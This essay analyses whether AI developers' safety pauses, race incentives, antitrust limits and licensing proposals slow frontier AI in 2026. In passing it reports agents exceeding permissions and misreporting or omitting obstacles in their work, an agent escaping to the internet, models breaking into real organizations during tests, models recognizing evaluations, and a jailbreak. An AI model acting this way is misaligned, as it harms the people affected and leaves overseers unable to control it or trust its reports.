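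In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software and is separate from the scrapped Astra update. It released the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) confirms that the company had scrapped the previous Astra update.

OpenAI did withhold a model, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so OpenAI might have scrapped it even if it had no concern about wider risks. The company also hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which would keep much of the work.

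OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and capabilities rose sharply between the two. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the older model ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts and the newer one in 53.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before letting more staff use the model for coding, OpenAI evaluated the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its own research environments and built a central system that can stop the models' tasks.

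GPT-6.2 has a milder version of the fault that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that when describing their work, both 6.2 models more often leave out the obstacles they met, and that in early tests they resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra did. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI adjusted the 6.2 models' refusals, said it was investigating the omissions, and released the models. It evidently had a good deal of discretion in applying whatever standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

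### Anthropic's delays

In the longest delay on record, Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. The model could find thousands of unpatched security flaws across major operating systems and browsers. In April, Anthropic gave around forty companies access through a limited program. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get in on the day of the announcement. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

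That is a large commercial sacrifice if his estimate is right. The effect on research is less clear, because Anthropic could keep using the model internally.

Anthropic restricted training too, after its models broke into three real organizations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Fortune reported that Anthropic had already been moving staff from April, when about 150 product engineers went over to security work, and that it also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Moving those engineers probably slowed Anthropic's products more than its research. The later transfer of over 100 employees to safety comes closer to affecting the work that advances the frontier.

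The delay to pretraining is the Anthropic measure that matters most for the forecast, because it postpones the start of a new model. Anthropic moved the run from November to January to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights against theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

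Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. The scope of this hold is hard to judge from outside. Customers still got three new models that autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

The company's last measure is a 14-day waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model during this period for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. The restriction is small, but it applies to the activity that worries him most, and the wait recurs with every such model unless Anthropic drops the rule.

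### Google and Meta

There is much less on record about restraint by the other large American developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

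Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted initial access, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). But the company did not slow its release schedule. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, although Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

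Most of the known restraint therefore comes from two companies, both of which had disclosed serious incidents. Google and Meta may have made decisions that they haven't announced, but nothing public suggests that either has paused training as OpenAI did.

### Are the delays too small?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic's waiting period is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days of delay.

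Both assumptions favor Anthropic. Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. His arithmetic covers only the 14-day rule, but adding six weeks for the pretraining delay would not change his conclusion. He believes a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He therefore objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors.

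In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against stopping AI development entirely: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds this unconvincing because Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how it would notice if it couldn't.

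Häggström and thezvi are mainly arguing about whether the restraint is enough to prevent a disaster, but restraint that falls far short of that could still slow development. Amodei's answer, however, suggests a limit on what Anthropic will do alone. He is prepared to accept delays of weeks, or months in the case of Mythos, but he would not stop entirely unless he changed his mind about whether safe development is possible. Altman similarly wrote in September that by pacing he did not mean stopping, and that progress would continue to be rapid.

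### Are they for show?

Critics suspected that safety talk was a commercial tactic before any of these delays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established companies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules made for companies that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write them and shut others out.

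Tech Trenches makes a more specific case against the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and the company alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on November 19. The second essay came 11 days after the listing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but the essay may have had little to do with it, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

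The dates are suggestive, but a company that releases models and raises money this often will have a commercial event close to almost any statement it makes. The author admits he can't prove that anyone chose the timing.

Anthropic's prospectus also counts against the idea that the company invented the delay for publicity. In its risk factors, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. Outsiders can't check whether the run would have been ready in November.

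The 14-day rule is harder still to verify. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which improves capabilities, though the same project can often do both. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge how to classify the work, but he does not say that anyone will check which jobs used a new model during the wait. Embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to check this. Anthropic has begun to work with some, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

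ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite their public calls to slow down. The releases show that neither company has accepted a long gap in sales. But a pause in training in August would mostly affect models due out months later, so the releases don't show that the pauses were fake.

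The companies' best answer to the claim that their restraint is publicity is what they gave up. Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for four months, and OpenAI stopped using its own frontier models for 11 days. Publicity alone doesn't explain such expensive decisions well. It better explains the November announcements, because they cost less and the public can't check them. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

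A company's motive for restraint matters to the forecast mainly because it affects how long the restraint will last. A delayed training run is just as late whatever the motive, but a company that delays for good publicity will stop when the publicity no longer justifies the lost time.

### What starts a pause and who ends it

The best-documented cases of 2026 look like this:

| Restraint | What prompted it | Length |
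|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back (Anthropic) | The model's hacking ability | February to June |
| Higher-risk RL environments paused (Anthropic) | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| RL training paused (OpenAI, August) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Largest RL run on hold (OpenAI) | The same attack, and Astra's possible hacking ability | Until August 28 |
| Frontier training and internal use paused (OpenAI, September) | An agent's escape to the internet | 11 days |
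| GPT-6.1 Astra scrapped (OpenAI) | Poor results on honesty and staying within permission | Permanent, with a successor seven weeks later |
| Pretraining postponed (Anthropic) | No incident | At least six weeks |
| Waiting period for new models (Anthropic) | No incident | 14 days per frontier model |

Six of the eight decisions followed an incident, a dangerous capability or a bad test result. The two exceptions, both by Anthropic, are the most recent. If they are the start of a pattern, restraint is coming to depend less on something going wrong first. However, two decisions by one company are weak evidence for this, and Anthropic made both after a summer of incidents that had changed how the whole industry talked about safety.

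The training pauses all lasted only weeks. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a third of the ten weeks of lost progress a year that would count as a slowdown. They delayed progress by less than 25 days, since smaller training runs continued in August. Anthropic's postponement comes closer to ten weeks, but it has happened only once so far.

In every case, the developer's own staff decided that there was a problem, chose what to stop, and declared the problem fixed. Outsiders sometimes gave the first warning, as Hugging Face did, but no outside body had the power to prolong a pause. This tends to keep pauses short. A company that stops because of a specific flaw in a sandbox can patch the flaw and start again, even if researchers still don't understand why the model tried to escape.

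More pauses of this kind are very likely. OpenAI's agents found security holes in nearly every service they attacked, and they probably missed some. Pachocki expects voluntary pauses to become common until the industry has shared safety limits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). The first premise therefore holds in its weak form, that companies will sometimes stop for safety reasons. A measurable slowdown needs the stronger form, in which several leading companies give up months of progress every year, and there is no evidence for that yet.

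## Whether restraint can last without an agreement

The pauses of 2026 delayed the companies by weeks. The usual objection to the forecast is that no company will accept the much greater disadvantage of losing months every year while its rivals keep going. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts an 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that every week of restraint gives rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Companies may therefore refuse to slow down first even if they all want the industry to slow down.

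The companies' leaders describe the problem in much the same way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Hassabis said he would probably stop if the other companies did. That is a coordination problem, which trust and good information might solve, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and other commentators describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it would keep racing even if all its rivals had stopped, and restraint needs enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases the dangers to the racer itself and makes opponents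 more likely to race.

### A race with one winner

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is pessimistic. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

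A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning but makes winning more dangerous, so each team cuts until the two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams will choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is how much capability matters in deciding the race and e is the enmity between teams. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. More teams or more enmity make every team less careful.

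What the teams know about each other also matters. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team can use it to work out how careful it can be and still win. When all capabilities are public, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes few precautions if the runner-up is close. Lowering hostility to e = 0.5 reduces the two-team risks from 33% and 42% to about 19% and 23%.

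Frontier AI in 2026 looks like the model's bad cases, with several companies a few months apart and watching one another's releases. But in the model, teams choose their precautions only once, and one team wins everything. A real developer releases several AI models a year, so it can slow down, see what its rivals do, and speed up again if they don't slow down too.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

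In the model, a single hazard rate represents the danger of racing, and the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and an unconditional race cannot. Between the cutoffs, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

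This is the most encouraging theoretical result for the forecast, since it means profit-seeking companies could pace themselves without a contract or government intervention. But they would have to believe that the danger to their own business is high, and in the model both firms know exactly how high it is. Real companies disagree about the danger, and Google and Meta, which have shown much less restraint than OpenAI and Anthropic, may think it is smaller.

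Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only on release, a firm that speeds up can gain a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails once the delay before release gets too long. Knowledge of rivals' work therefore has the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model, because here it lets a company see that its rival is still holding back. This is a good reason to use embedded evaluators, provided they are allowed to tell rivals or the public what they find.

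An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds uncertainty about whether a firm's rival will ever stop. When trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can backfire because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

There is a little experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players did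 choose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to do so when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, and the effect of position was statistically borderline, so the evidence is only suggestive. If companies behave similarly, though, one reckless competitor could undo the restraint of several others.

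### When holding back pays

A company acting alone should hold back when:

*fall in the chance of an incident × the company's own loss from it > lost revenue + lost position*

Lost position means the future profit that a company gives up because rivals have caught up or moved further ahead.

Consider a hypothetical developer that could delay a model by six weeks. The delay would cut the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 3%, and an incident would cost the company $200 billion, so the delay saves $4 billion on average. It also costs $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in position. The delay is worth it, but only just, and small changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer:

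| Hypothetical case | Fall in chance (percentage points) | Company's own loss | Average saving | Lost revenue and position | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | $200bn | $4bn | $3bn | Hold back |
| A rival is close behind | 2 | $200bn | $4bn | $6bn | Carry on |
| The delay fixes less | 1 | $200bn | $2bn | $3bn | Carry on |
| The delay fixes less, but courts award heavy damages | 1 | $400bn | $4bn | $3bn | Hold back |
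| The delay fixes less, but rivals slow down too | 1 | $200bn | $2bn | $1bn | Hold back |
| A small chance of catastrophe | 0.1 | $2,000bn | $2bn | $3bn | Carry on |

The last case is the most worrying. A company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. If the catastrophe would cost everyone else $100 trillion, the delay would be worth another $100 billion to them, but the company would still lose money by waiting.

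A company therefore gains most from restraint when the danger falls mainly on the company itself, delay clearly reduces that danger, and no rival is close. This fits what happened in 2026 fairly well, since most of the pauses followed a company's own accident or a fault in its own model. By the same calculation, a company has much less reason to wait because of a danger that a rival would create anyway.

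Legal liability can increase the company's own loss. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. If such cases succeed, carelessness becomes more expensive. But an opinion article in Common Dreams points out that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and nobody can pay compensation after an existential catastrophe. Liability therefore discourages hacks and data leaks better than it discourages the worst outcomes.

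Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so the company could lose revenue quickly if it fell behind. But a pause in training may cost less than this suggests. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, who wanted more computing power than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Because Anthropic treats its chips as a shared pool, it could use some of those freed by postponing a training run to serve paying customers, though this helps only while they are still happy with the older model.

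Restraint could help or hurt a company's ability to recruit and keep researchers. According to Financial Express, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and reportedly gave up shares because he thought the companies were racing toward superintelligence without knowing how to control it. A more careful company might keep people like him but lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models.

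Theft of model weights is a simpler case. A thief gets the finished model without paying to train it, so a company that delays to improve security is protecting its own lead. Such a delay is one of the easiest to justify to investors, and security was part of Anthropic's stated reason for postponing pretraining.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long hoped that one careful company can change its rivals' incentives. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a safety practice, customers and employees come to expect it, and rivals copy it to keep up. Moran reports that on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei said he wanted the whole industry to improve, whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

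The race to the top seems to work best for practices that don't slow a company down much. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and rivals then made similar promises, though evaluators have so far received less access than promised. The record is worse for commitments that would cause longer delays, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. The company's 14-day waiting period will be a better test of the idea, because a rival can match it only by giving up research time.

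### The rising price of a month

If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. Rodriguez argues that a company that paused would fall much further behind once AI could do all the work of AI research. A competitor could then run thousands of AI researchers around the clock and get several months' worth of research done during a one-month pause, and those AI researchers would keep improving.

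If AI makes research *k* times as fast, a company that pauses for *m* months loses *k* × *m* months of progress at the old speed. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a six-week halt to all capability work would lose 12 weeks of progress at the old speed. At five times the old speed, it would lose 30 weeks. Anthropic should lose less from its actual delay, because it stopped only one large run.

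The paused company might still be only six weeks behind if it can work as fast as its rival once it restarts. But customers compare the models available on the same day, and they would notice a six-week gap much more than they do now. The rival could also use its temporary lead to win contracts and raise money for more chips, which would make the gap harder to close.

Automation can also make a pause more useful, because AI can help with alignment research. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But if AI speeds up capability research much more than safety research, companies will see more and more to lose by waiting, even as waiting becomes more important.

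Anthropic has also told investors how much it depends on this kind of research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's prospectus describes a business built around "closing the loop," or having AI improve AI, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Such a plan would give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its waits short.

### Shareholders and computing contracts

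Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has also promised about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost entirely for computing power and the infrastructure behind it, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

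Reuters had reported a lower figure in September, based on a confidential draft. It said Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this either could not be cancelled or had to be paid even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, warns that published totals use different methods, so the gap between them doesn't reflect only new spending.

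Anthropic can afford a short delay. It owes $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the flotation brought in more. The financial pressure will come later, when the computing capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would then cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. The company has to keep growing very quickly to pay for them, and that will be difficult if its models fall behind.

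Common Dreams argues that fixed contracts and quarterly guidance to shareholders give the company a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. Once pension and index funds hold the shares, millions of ordinary investors will also have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

However, those investors can't outvote the seven co-founders, who control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, which it may need to do again.

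On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi is less hopeful. He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise pace development only if the whole industry does. The pretraining delay shows that it will go a little further. Investors will probably tolerate more delays of a few weeks, but a delay of several months would be much harder to defend unless something had gone badly wrong.

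### Why a pact may be illegal

An agreement would remove much of this pressure, because rivals would have to slow down too, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a pause agreement this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

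Safety might not be an adequate defense even if a court weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pact on frontier AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

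To make a pact work, companies would need to make firm commitments, notify one another of problems, check compliance and punish anyone who cheated. These steps would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

Each company faces much less legal risk if it decides for itself whether to pause, even under heavy public pressure, because the relevant antitrust law applies only to agreements. Companies could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would test their models and tell them when to pause. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact but still risky, since one company's failed test would delay another company's product. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could clarify what is allowed.

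Uncoordinated restraint avoids the antitrust problem because nobody has promised anything to a competitor. The lack of a promise also makes it less stable, because a company can start again whenever it likes and its rivals have no right to check whether it ever stopped.

### Pausing after a failed test

The most developed alternative to separate pauses dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that dangerous test results should trigger a pause across the industry. Their scheme has five steps:

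1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer investigates the capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

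Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research.

Under such a scheme, the discovery of Mythos's hacking ability could have stopped work on comparable models at OpenAI and Google until someone had found adequate safeguards. Instead Anthropic held its model back alone and, by Amodei's estimate, lost much of its lead. A coordinated pause would spread the delay across developers and end once the problem was solved.

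Alaga and Schuett's scheme doesn't set the danger thresholds or define which models count as similar, and a company that wanted to keep working would have an incentive to argue that its model was different. The scheme also depends on testing models, which are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested.

A scheme in which developers test their models and pause if one fails could work in four ways. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or accept the decisions of a shared auditor. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. The voluntary version is closest to what happened in 2026, except that one company's pause did not oblige any other to stop. A legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and it would also bind unwilling developers.

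## Licensing and the delay it would add

Short of a ban, a license is the strictest rule a government can apply to a frontier model, and most rules on AI ask for much less. How much a rule slows a developer depends mainly on whether the developer has to wait for anybody:

| Duty | What it requires | Does the developer have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results, and report incidents | No |
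| Registration | Give an authority basic details of the company or model | No |
| Mandatory testing | Put each model through certain tests | Until the tests end |
| Audit | Let an outsider check the tests and safeguards | Only if the audit must come before release |
| Power to withdraw | Take a model off the market if an authority orders it | No |
| License | Get approval first | Until the authority decides |

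Licensing differs most from a power to withdraw models when the authority is undecided. A model that needs a license stays off the market while the authority decides, whereas it stays on sale if the authority can only withdraw it.

### What the current rules require

None of the main American or European rules on frontier models requires a license. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that does all this can release a model without waiting for the state's approval.

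Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. The RAISE Act also involves registration, beginning in November 2026, before the law's start date of January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Disclosures can fail to show what a company actually does. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and follow another.

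Two other California bills concern who would inspect AI developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state recognize private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would make developers wait for approval, though either could help supply inspectors for a future licensing system.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models, test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine companies that refuse. Companies still don't need the Commission's approval before they start selling a model.

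The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the review can last up to 30 days, and the order directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The White House had called off a signing in May after Sacks reportedly warned the president that voluntary review could become mandatory.

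Outsiders know little about how the review works. Leicht's *Locked Down* said in August that the administration had refused to publish its framework. A month later, advocates were still asking for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). When the idea of a federal review first surfaced in May, Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) objected that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

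The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September has even less legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. But it covers training as well as release, so it is broader than most licensing proposals. The accord also acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

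### Eighteen days of export controls

The closest thing to a frontier AI license came from a law meant for other purposes. On June 12, ten days after Trump's order and days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a license to export either model. The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), a partner that CNN identified as Amazon had found one for Fable. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied.

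The restriction covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for future models (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

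The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case of the United States using export control law directly against AI models. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* went further, saying America had "started licensing AI releases". That was true of two models for 18 days, but the requirement came after their release and applied to a single company, and the government published no standard for models to meet. A licensing system would apply to every frontier developer, and developers would know in advance what they had to show.

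The episode still matters for the forecast. One reported flaw alarmed an administration that opposed slowing AI down enough that it stopped the sale of two of the world's most advanced models without any new law.

### Proposals for a license

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system with an independent oversight body that September. Congress enacted neither proposal. California's SB 1047 would have required less, mainly safety plans and a legal duty to take reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it the following year. By June 2026 Altman was more guarded. He still thought extensive testing was reasonable, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

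That same month Anthropic published a proposal modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. As Amodei describes it, a qualified outside tester would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

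An airliner can't carry passengers until aviation regulators certify it. Amodei's essay leaves open whether an AI developer would need a similar license before releasing a model, or could release it once the tests were over unless the government vetoed it.

His November essay proposed extending the government's reach through principles described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The first would require developers to provide risk assessments and disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or testers they license would examine each model. The government could block a commercial release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, with a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

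Anthropic's lobbyists have supported something weaker. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the only bill they have promoted was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that draft would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The choice of wording could determine the outcome in most cases. A model that makes ordinary hackers considerably more effective might well be an unacceptable risk, but officials would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

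Before Anthropic went public, the economist Jeffrey Sachs proposed in Common Dreams that no frontier developer should be able to sell shares to the public without a federal license. To get one, a company would need independent evaluation of its models before deployment, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the models could do. An authority could pause the company's training or deployment regardless of its computing contracts. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta, would also need a license for their frontier work. Sachs points out that when Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, it did so only under federal license. Anthropic listed in November without a license, so Congress can no longer delay that listing, but the proposed rule for listed companies could still cover Anthropic.

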